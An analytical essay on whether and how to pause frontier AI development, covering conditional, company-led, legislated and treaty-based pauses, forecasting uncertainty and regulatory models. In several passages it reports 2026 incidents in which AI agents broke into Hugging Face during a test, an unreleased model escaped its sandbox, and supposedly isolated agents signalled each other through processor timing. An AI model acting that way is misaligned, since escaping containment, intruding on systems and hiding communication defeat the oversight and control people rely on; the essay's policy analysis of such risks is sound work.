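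As an invented example, suppose AGI would arrive with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A year's pause beforehand cuts the risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent. A year's pause once AGI exists cuts it by 60 per cent, to 8 per cent. If there is an even chance of a late pause, the expected risk is 14 per cent without an early pause and 12.6 per cent with one. The early pause also adds a year of background risk, at 1 per cent. It still lowers the total risk unless it reduces the chance of a late pause from 50 per cent to below about 45 per cent. If it raised that chance to 70 per cent, the expected risk at launch would fall to about 10 per cent. So the effect of an early pause on people's willingness to pause again can easily matter more than the safety work done during it, and nobody has good evidence about whether it would make them more or less willing.

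Governments can also prepare for a late pause without pausing early. Employees of the leading AI companies took this position in July 2026 in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version had 1,171 signatories. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" but didn't ask it to use that option yet. One signatory, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that AI companies should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

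### Conditional and partial pauses

One proposal from the 2023 debate would require companies to pause once tests showed that a model had reached a set level of danger. The threshold might be, for example, completing 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80 per cent reliability. A company could continue only after producing good evidence that the danger wouldn't arise.

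This has several advantages over an immediate halt. Researchers would spend the pause with more capable models. Most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing. Support might also grow as the evidence of danger became clearer, which would allow a longer pause. The main drawbacks are that a company could try to game the tests and that the tests could miss the danger. The proposal set the trigger low to address the second problem.

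Scher's group would object that these tests take place after training. That matters if a model can do serious harm before its release. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, suggest that it can. Those agents couldn't have caused a catastrophe, but testing more powerful ones would require much better containment. A conditional pause also needs a trustworthy tester and somebody with the power to act on the results. The American and British testing institutes lack that power, and the EU AI Office has it only within the European market.

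In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would immediately stop improving general AI and building the chips for it. But he feared that campaigning for this might produce a much weaker pause that covered only part of the problem. One country might pause while its researchers moved to another. A ban might cover large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once it ended. Or the rules might be so loose that only conscientious developers followed them, which would let everyone else pull ahead. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

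Karnofsky guessed that a limit on training set by US law, with broad public support, would probably be good even if enforcement started weak and other countries hadn't yet joined. He expected it to show the rest of the world that the danger was serious. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next party in power was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgement. The two pauses could restrict exactly the same training runs and differ mainly in the institutions behind them.

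He was more comfortable with "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise in advance to stop under certain conditions. People who disagree about how likely the danger is can still agree on what to do if it appears. He expected such promises to need stricter regulation to back them, and the record of 2026 suggests he was right.

### A frontrunner uses up its lead

Bostrom compares three ways to pause and finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to stop by itself while it is ahead. This requires no new agency or treaty, and the pause is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. If the danger is clear enough, the competitor might agree to stop as well. The size of the lead limits how long the developer can pause alone. Bostrom puts the lead at a few months and isn't sure which company has it.

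A pause by a single company may strengthen its safety teams, but it does nothing for a government's capacity. It also does very little for accountability, because the company alone decides what counts as safe and when to resume.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge was a conditional pause, while the new policy is closer to a pause that uses up a lead. The new policy is weakest in a close race, when a company is under the most pressure to cut corners.

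Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work several times in 2026.

| Company | Period in 2026 | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Summer | Outside tests of hacking ability, and its riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Six to 11 days |
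| Anthropic | From November | The main training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

The first three followed the kinds of incident described earlier. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

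The September pause shows that a company can make progress in a short time when the problem is specific. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* says OpenAI discovered the problem on 20 September and restarted training on 1 October. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian wire report, says the company announced the wider halt on Friday 25 September. OpenAI built an offline copy of parts of the web for its models to practise on, and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. In one test, agents that were supposed to be isolated passed messages to each other through tiny differences in a processor's timing. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, and it expects to need more pauses as new problems appear.

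Anthropic's latest delay was different because no incident caused it. On 30 November Amodei said that the company had postponed training from November to January to meet a higher standard of safety first. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was too slow. He expects smaller research projects, which are continuing, to make up some of the lost time. If training starts in January, the next model should therefore arrive less than six weeks late. Anthropic had listed its shares only 11 days before the announcement, so it has had little time to learn how public shareholders respond to a pause.

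These pauses are better evidence of willingness than a promise, since each company lost some time to its rivals by pausing. But none was planned to last more than about two months. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours that day. Four days later, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting this into practice would be harder. The companies have not yet paused together, and competition law may discourage them from trying. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

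By the end of November, Amodei had concluded that only a law could make every company comply.

### A government moratorium

The legislation Amodei proposes would slow AI without stopping it. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it themselves. Independent evaluators would work inside each company, and the government could block a training run or a release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

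That waiting period would have more effect as AI development sped up. If a company produced a new model every six months, each with the help of the last, the wait would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months at most. If AI shortened the cycle to two months, a 60-day wait would double it. The rule would have the most effect in the period Shulman worries about, and nobody would have to recognise that the period had begun. It would have much less effect if companies could keep using the previous model to improve their systems while they waited.

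On the same day, OpenAI's leaders made their own proposal, for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This is a conditional pause at the level of superintelligence, and it raises the same problem of who would judge the proof.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which big companies use regulation to hold back smaller ones. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but developers of many small custom models can't. A computing threshold like the one in the FRONTIER Act would exempt most of those developers. Many safety advocates worry about smaller models that users can download and strip of their safeguards, and the threshold would exempt those too.

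thezvi makes the opposite criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubting that good management and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Anthropic hopes to spread better practices by competing at the frontier. thezvi thinks this draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that Anthropic's idea of responsible practice is "still woefully inadequate".

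A moratorium would go further than any of these proposals by stopping all development for a time. It could last longer than one company's lead and would bind every company, including the least careful. It would need a clear legal basis, technical staff who can recognise a forbidden training run, and courts that can settle disputes. A government that built all this would have more capacity afterwards, whatever it did about AI next.

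Bostrom thinks that this kind of pause could fail in many more ways. Officials might produce "safety theater", in which companies fill in forms instead of reducing the risk. AI companies might unite against the rules and push safety researchers aside. If an exemption for national security moved the work into the military, accountability would decline even as government capacity grew. He expects a moratorium designed by pragmatic officials to be easier to end than one that comes from a mass movement against AI. A rule that allowed AGI once it met safety standards might be better than either in theory, but nobody may be able to write the standards precisely enough.

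In the United States, the version that Karnofsky thought would probably be good isn't feasible for now, because Trump would probably veto it. If Trump ordered a pause himself, his successor could revoke it in January 2029. That possibility would give companies a reason to keep buying chips and preparing their next training runs for that date, which would make the end of the pause more dangerous.

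### An international prohibition

Bostrom thinks a treaty might avoid the drift towards secrecy that a national exemption would encourage, if it covered military projects and allowed proper inspection. But it would need the most demanding institutions of the three, because governments that distrust each other would have to find hidden projects and agree on what to do about them.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who include Barnett, sets numerical limits for the kind of restraint Barnett describes in *The Closing Window*. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and each could make its own checks on the other. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the threshold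 at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows.

Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a site where inspectors could check their use. The agreement would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence. Without that ban, even at the slower rate of progress in algorithms given earlier, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. The group thinks officials could enforce the ban, with help from whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

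Countries that broke the rules, or that refused to join and kept developing AI, would face sanctions and eventually other steps to disrupt their projects. The halt could last decades. It might end once researchers had a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and governments had set up a closely monitored international project to continue the work.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up the American lead, delay useful technology and create powers that a government could abuse. They argue that the present course is worse for accountability, because if a company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. This comparison is fair only if the halt prevents that outcome. If the agreement lasted long enough to create strong surveillance and then collapsed, the world could face both government abuse of those powers and a superintelligence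 controlled by a few people. Scher and colleagues also concede that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and breaking it to build superintelligence first.

Another danger is that the prohibition never ends. Bostrom compares launching to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can keep putting off for another minute. Each new group of leaders could postpone the launch again if they are healthy and comfortable enough to prefer waiting. Competition would probably prevent this in a world with many developers, but a single international body would have no competitors.

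One reader who supports a global pause dismissed most of Bostrom's list as straw men. The reader argued that if signatories cheat, or if research moves elsewhere or continues until there is an overhang, the pause hasn't happened, so these cases don't count against a successful one. The reader also thought that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, but that one in 2026 probably wouldn't. Controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons haven't produced global totalitarianism, the reader added, and people are already learning to live with weaker AI systems and could keep doing so during a pause.

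A badly designed pause doesn't show what a good one would do, but campaigners can't choose which kind they get. Suppose a campaign has a 30 per cent chance of producing a pause that cuts the transition risk by 5 percentage points, a 40 per cent chance of producing a leaky one that raises it by 2 points, and a 30 per cent chance of having no effect. The campaign would reduce the risk by an expected 0.7 points, so it would be worth supporting. If the leaky pause raised the risk by 4 points instead, the campaign would slightly raise the expected risk. The comparison with weapons is also incomplete, because weapons controls mostly restrict specialised materials, whereas the draft agreement would also stop a line of civilian research that companies expect to be enormously profitable.

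### Does a pause need the institutions it is meant to wait for?

A common reason for wanting a pause is that governments aren't ready for transformative AI. One objection is that governments too weak to manage AI are also too weak to enforce a pause, and that if they were strong enough to enforce one, they might not need it.

The objection has some force against the draft agreement. Its designers say that the political will for it doesn't exist, and it would require the US and China to inspect each other's data centres for decades when they haven't yet published rules for an incident channel. But it is easier to stop a large training run than to ensure that a superintelligence is safe and that nobody uses it to seize power. An inspector can tell whether a data centre is idle without understanding the model that would have run there. Governments might therefore be able to enforce a halt before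 they can manage a launch.

Both pauses in biology also began before anyone had written the rules that replaced them. They relied on trust among scientists or on public funding, neither of which would restrain AI companies in two rival countries. But the biology pauses show that a pause can start while institutions are weak and help build stronger ones.

The institutions a pause requires therefore depend on its length and scope. Bostrom describes a modest version in which the United States and China, about level in the race, suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. This is much closer to what the two governments can already do than a worldwide ban on research would be. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Each stage would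 need only slightly stronger institutions than the one before. The plan could stall at any stage, but the early steps would still be useful.

A well-enforced pause would also be evidence that institutions are stronger than they seemed. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that governments are strong enough to handle transformative AI well. Suppose also that strong governments would manage a well-enforced pause half the time, and weak ones only one time in 20. Seeing such a pause should then raise that person's estimate to about 71 per cent, and seeing none should lower it to about 12 per cent.

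Governments that could run a long global pause would probably be able to use it, so opponents who say such a pause would do harm because today's governments would waste it are imagining a very unlikely combination. The 2023 proposal for conditional pauses made a similar point about a permanent, worldwide halt, which would take so much cooperation that the same countries could probably deal with many of their other problems too, and would have less need of AGI. But stronger institutions would also make the transition itself less dangerous, leaving less risk for a pause to remove. Campaigners also can't assume in advance that such institutions exist, because the evidence would come only with the pause.

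How the pause came about would also matter. After a frightening accident, governments might enforce a halt for a few months and then lose interest, which would be little evidence of their capacity to do anything harder. Two authoritarian governments might enforce a pause very well, which would be good evidence of their capacity and will, but no reason to trust them with the AI they built afterwards.

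## How can one decide when timelines and government capacity are both uncertain?

A judgement about delay rests on several quantities, some of which people have measured and some of which they can only guess.

| Quantity | What exists today | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that transformative AI arrives in each year | Forecasts, which for the two years before January 2029 run from about 3 per cent to 50 per cent or more | Forecastable, with wide disagreement |
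| Quality of institutions in each year | Staff counts, laws in force, expert ratings | Measured for the recent past, forecastable until about 2029, guessed after that |
| How much that quality changes transition risk | Arguments and invented examples | Guessed |
| How a pause changes the arrival date | Models of research speed and of how fast rivals catch up | Partly forecastable |
| How a pause changes institutions | Two pauses in biology and a few short ones at AI companies | Guessed |
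| How all these move together | Arguments | Guessed |

The estimate of how institutions affect risk is the hardest to improve. Forecasters could be asked how likely a catastrophe is with and without a strict licensing law. But a government might pass such a law because AI had already become frightening, so forecasters might expect more danger with the law than without it, even if the law itself reduces risk. Nobody could score their answers in time to inform the decision, either. Smaller questions are easier to check, such as whether models tested by a government institute cause fewer serious incidents than untested ones.

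Correlation between timelines and government capacity is easy to overlook because most estimates are averages. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances quickly, transformative AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in the two years before January 2029, and alarming incidents make the risk 5 percentage points lower under the next administration than under the present one. In the other, AI advances slowly, the chance is 10 per cent, and the risk is 5 points higher under the next administration. By moving arrival past the change of administration, a two-year delay lowers the risk by 3 points in the fast future and raises it by 0.5 points in the slow one, an average reduction of 1.25 points. Multiplying the averages would miss this reduction, because the two administrations are equally safe on average.

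If fast progress causes political disorder instead, the signs reverse and the delay raises the risk by 1.25 points. Someone could therefore forecast both AI and politics well and still be wrong about whether a delay raises or lowers the risk.

### What would it be worth to know more?

The *value of information* is how much a decision's expected outcome improves if one resolves an uncertainty first. Suppose a delay would change institutions in a way that is equally likely to lower the transition risk by 5 points or raise it by 6. On average the risk would rise by half a point, so without more knowledge it is better not to delay. Someone who could find out first would delay only if the risk would fall. That would lower the risk by 5 points half the time and leave it unchanged otherwise, so the knowledge is worth 2.5 points.

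If technical safety work during the delay lowers the risk by 3 points in both cases, the two outcomes become a gain of 8 points and a loss of 3. The best choice is now to delay, for an average gain of 2.5 points. Knowing which outcome to expect before deciding would raise the average gain to 4 points, adding only 1.5.

| Gain from technical work | Best choice without knowing | Average gain | Average gain if one knows first | Value of knowing |
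|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | Don't delay | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 points | Either | 0 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 3 points | Delay | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 points | Delay | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Information about institutions is most valuable when the arguments for and against delay are almost evenly balanced. If technical work adds more than 6 points, delay helps even in the bad case, so no information about institutions would change the decision.

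Evidence about future governments is never certain. If there is no technical gain, a study that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 1.4 points, compared with 2.5 for one that is always right. If the technical gain is 3 points, the 80 per cent study is worth only 0.4. With that same gain, a study that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because delay would be the better choice even after bad news.

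Waiting for an answer is also risky, since AI might arrive first. The election of November 2028 will provide the best evidence about who will govern from January 2029. If technical work is worth 3 points, delaying now gains 2.5 points on average, while waiting for the election result gains 4 if there is still time to delay. Assuming a later delay would work equally well, waiting is better only if the chance that AI arrives before the result is below 37.5 per cent. Current forecasts fall on both sides of that figure, so people who agree about politics may still disagree about whether to wait.

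A delay that can end early may be better than either choice. Suppose a government starts a delay now and lifts it halfway through if the news is bad, keeping half the technical gain and avoiding the worse institutions. The average gain is then 4.75 points. But this works only if officials lift the delay when the news is bad, and if there is no dangerous overhang when they do.

### Setting rules before knowing how well safety research works

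The gain from technical work is also uncertain. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that gain. Gan's model covers the period between an Automated Coder and AI that beats the top human experts. In the model, a company divides its growing supply of computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research.

The regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard will not exceed about 5 per cent, or 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. The monthly hazard is roughly the chance in a given month that people permanently lose control of AI. The regulator also wants to promise that AI will reach every level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would have caught up by then.

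Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes. Without any safety work, the last system in the period would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research would have to halve the danger nearly six times. At the rate Gan assumes, a company that put all its computing into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, the 18 that development takes at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than about 57 per cent as productive as assumed, 30 months isn't enough, and the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

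That is a bare minimum, since the company also has to develop the AI. Gan works out a plan in which the company spends the first year only on safety research and then follows its normal development path a year late. As noted earlier, growth in computing power then leaves most of that power free for more safety research. The company can keep both promises under this plan if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 per cent, the model doesn't establish whether any plan would work.

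At 69 per cent, the plan leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get no service from the company for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of what its services would have been worth to them over five years. If the regulator could show that research is at least as productive as assumed, a plan with only seven and a half months of initial safety research would meet both promises and cut customers' loss by about two-thirds, to 4.1 per cent.

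The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the 12 months are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not estimates of the real danger, and it offered the first two "for the sake of example". Gan based the productivity of safety research on another of the project's guesses, that a good system of risk limits could cut the danger from 75 to about 40 per cent, and chose the rate of research at which a 12-month pause would achieve the same cut. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower risks, with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Starting from a lower risk leaves the 57 and 69 per cent thresholds unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

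The model leaves out how institutions behave. It assumes that the company always obeys, that the assessors measure the hazard correctly, and that the rival matters only as a fixed deadline. The AI Futures Project itself expects companies to press assessors to call their systems safe, and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could resist. If assessors gave in and reported half the true hazard, a company could appear to respect the ceiling while running twice the permitted risk. Institutional decline could therefore break the promise even if safety research went as well as Gan assumes.

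The ceiling also provides less protection than it seems to, since a hazard of 5 per cent a month for 30 months means a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. The risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

A regulator could instead fix how companies divide their computing, which would make the dates certain but leave the risk dependent on how well safety research worked. In one example, a company may use 7.7 per cent of its computing to develop more capable AI and must use 25 per cent for safety, so development takes a year longer. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer. Under a ceiling, disappointing safety research lengthens the delay instead. If the research is half as productive as assumed, the delay grows to 25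 months, more than twice what the rival's progress allows.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Gan's regulator commits to a rule at the start, whereas *Technology Speed Limits*, by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), studies a regulator who learns along the way. In their model, people learn about a technology by scaling it up, which they can't undo, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, care less about harm to other people, or expect a larger share of the gains.

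Their solution is an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the company may have scaled the technology by each date. The regulator uses the evidence so far to set each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. The company may go more slowly. In the model, the company is always at least as willing to gamble as society is, so if it wants to hold back, society is better off letting it.

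Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever extra information the company has and however keen it is to take risks. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one that is "time-consistent", meaning the regulator never has a reason to replace it later.

That property would be useful for a delay that outlasts a government, but the proof assumes that the regulator's aims never change. A new president who cared less about catastrophe, or more about beating China, could raise the limit on their first day in office. The model also has no rival country, so going slowly never gives another country the lead.

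In an extension, waiting also gives governments time to build institutions and researchers time to find protections, so a dangerous technology has some chance of becoming safe in each period. That chance may be lower if the technology has already spread widely. An adaptive limit is still the best rule. But the extension doesn't allow a safe technology to become dangerous, so it can't represent a government that gets worse.

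Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem also doesn't give a number for the limit, and they leave open where to set it, who should decide and how to enforce it. In June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator with an adaptive limit would have needed to reconsider that limit within weeks, though one break-in doesn't prove that the 2023 call was right.

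### Policies that suit several forecasts

Some policies may be sensible whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, and whether the next government is better or worse, but probably fewer than it seems. Marsh warns in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that some proposals look great at first but fail when one traces their effects through a particular scenario.

The usual proposal is to build government expertise, and Winter and Bullock argue that governments should do this without trying to predict when transformative AI will come. Recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably be too late. They suggest hiring more specialists than today's rules require and forming a reserve of private-sector experts for emergencies. They would spend almost without limit, because so much is at stake that even a 5 per cent chance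 of helping would justify the cost. But that reasoning would justify nearly any harmless project, so it doesn't help a government choose where to send the few specialists it can find.

Expertise also determines what other rules can achieve. One proposed federal framework would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

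Suppose a hiring programme takes two years to have any effect and then lowers the transition risk by 2 points. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance that AI arrives within those two years should expect the programme to lower the risk by 1 point, while someone who sees a 3 per cent chance should expect nearly 2. Both should support it. The first person also has more reason to want a delay, since extra time would make the programme more likely to take effect before AI arrives.

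Building government expertise holds up better under uncertainty about AI than under uncertainty about government, because a capable government can be dangerous if it isn't accountable. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason. They cite the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, in which the administration appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

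Publishing information is safer because it also strengthens accountability. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that companies publish how far AI has automated their own research. Forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive partly because they lack this information, so publishing it would also improve their estimates.

Governments can also preserve the means to pause, for example by tracking chips as Barnett recommends. Cheaper monitoring would help too. In Gan's model of a pause between rival powers, an agreement can last about 25 months if both sides do safety research and can verify each other's. Halving the cost of monitoring can extend an agreement to about 32 months.

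The AI Futures Project's members disagree about whether a sharp slowdown today would be clearly good, but they all want to try a mild one immediately so that officials can practise running it. Their main suggestion is to require companies to use 5 to 20 per cent of their computing power for safety research and publish the results.

The value of being able to pause depends, however, on how well officials would use that ability. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the objection that regulators with new powers may find reasons to use them. In the first example above, with no technical gain, a government that decided at random whether to delay would raise the risk by a quarter of a point on average. Someone who expects officials to choose that badly has a reason to keep a pause difficult.

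### Evidence instead of dates

A law that began a pause on 1 January 2028 would come too late if AI automated its own research in 2027, and years too early if that happened in 2035. A rule triggered by test results doesn't depend on the date. Winter and Bullock favour such rules, and would let an agency update the definitions. Fixed definitions can become outdated quickly. A 2024 Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

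Such a rule can still take effect too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin around the Automated Coder stage, but by the time everyone agreed that AI had reached that stage, it might already have passed more dangerous ones.

One rule avoids this problem by adjusting to the speed of AI progress. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies should use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. This would slow progress a lot if AI is improving fast, but only a little if it is improving slowly, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as a new one. People who disagree about the speed of progress could therefore all accept the rule.

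Gan's results are a reason for caution about this idea. A 21-month lag would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. The lag slows development most near the end, when the systems already in use are most dangerous.

A trigger could depend on institutions too. A pause might end once an agency had hired its inspectors and completed a trial evaluation, instead of after a fixed number of months. The delay would then last until the improvement that justified it had been made. But a government that wanted to prolong the pause could leave the inspectors' posts empty.

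### Better politics or better plans?

Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, argues that people should work on the political environment before they write detailed policies for superintelligence. He expects a gap, probably of years, between the widespread use of AGI (systems that do human-level economic work on a large scale) and the arrival of superintelligence. During that gap, he expects politicians to be open to drastic measures, some prudent and some disastrous. Nobody knows what superintelligence will be like, what risks it will bring or how capable governments will be by then, so he thinks much of the policy people write for it now will address the wrong problems.

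Leicht is more confident about what could make the politics go badly. AGI could replace many white-collar workers at once, and the backlash could lead to crackdowns on AI or to social programmes that governments can't sustain. Countries without access to AGI could fall behind, and some might attack a rival before it grew stronger. Officials could also lose track of the technology. An accident might prompt them to act, but with so many warnings at once they might miss the important one.

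He therefore wants researchers to study the effects on jobs and involve unions and political parties early. He also wants more countries to have access to advanced AI, and more people who understand it to work in government. If he is right that AGI will disrupt politics, fast progress will tend to coincide with bad institutions unless somebody prepares. This matches the version of the earlier two-futures example in which delay past the inauguration raises the risk.

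Short timelines are the main objection to this programme. Leicht acknowledges that his argument doesn't suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. Parties and unions could do little in the 18 months of the AI Futures Project's example, and the decisive choices might be made before many people lost their jobs. Governments would have to use whatever plans already existed, even rough ones.

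The choice depends on how likely a long gap is. Suppose political groundwork lowers the risk by 3 points if the gap lasts more than a year, and does nothing otherwise. Suppose a detailed plan lowers it by 2 points if the gap is short, but by only half a point if it is long, because most of the plan will be out of date by then. Groundwork is then the better use of effort if the chance of a long gap is above about 44 per cent. Alexander's estimate for a similar gap was 75 per cent, while someone who expects an explosion might say 20 per cent. Getting informed people into government would help in both cases, since they could improve the politics during a long gap or carry out a plan during a short one.

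A delay could also give Leicht's programme the time it needs, but its effect would depend on when it happened. A delay before AGI would let governments prepare for the disruption. A delay between AGI and superintelligence would give them longer to adjust to lost jobs and nervous rivals, but it would also prolong the period in which angry voters and frightened leaders might make bad decisions.
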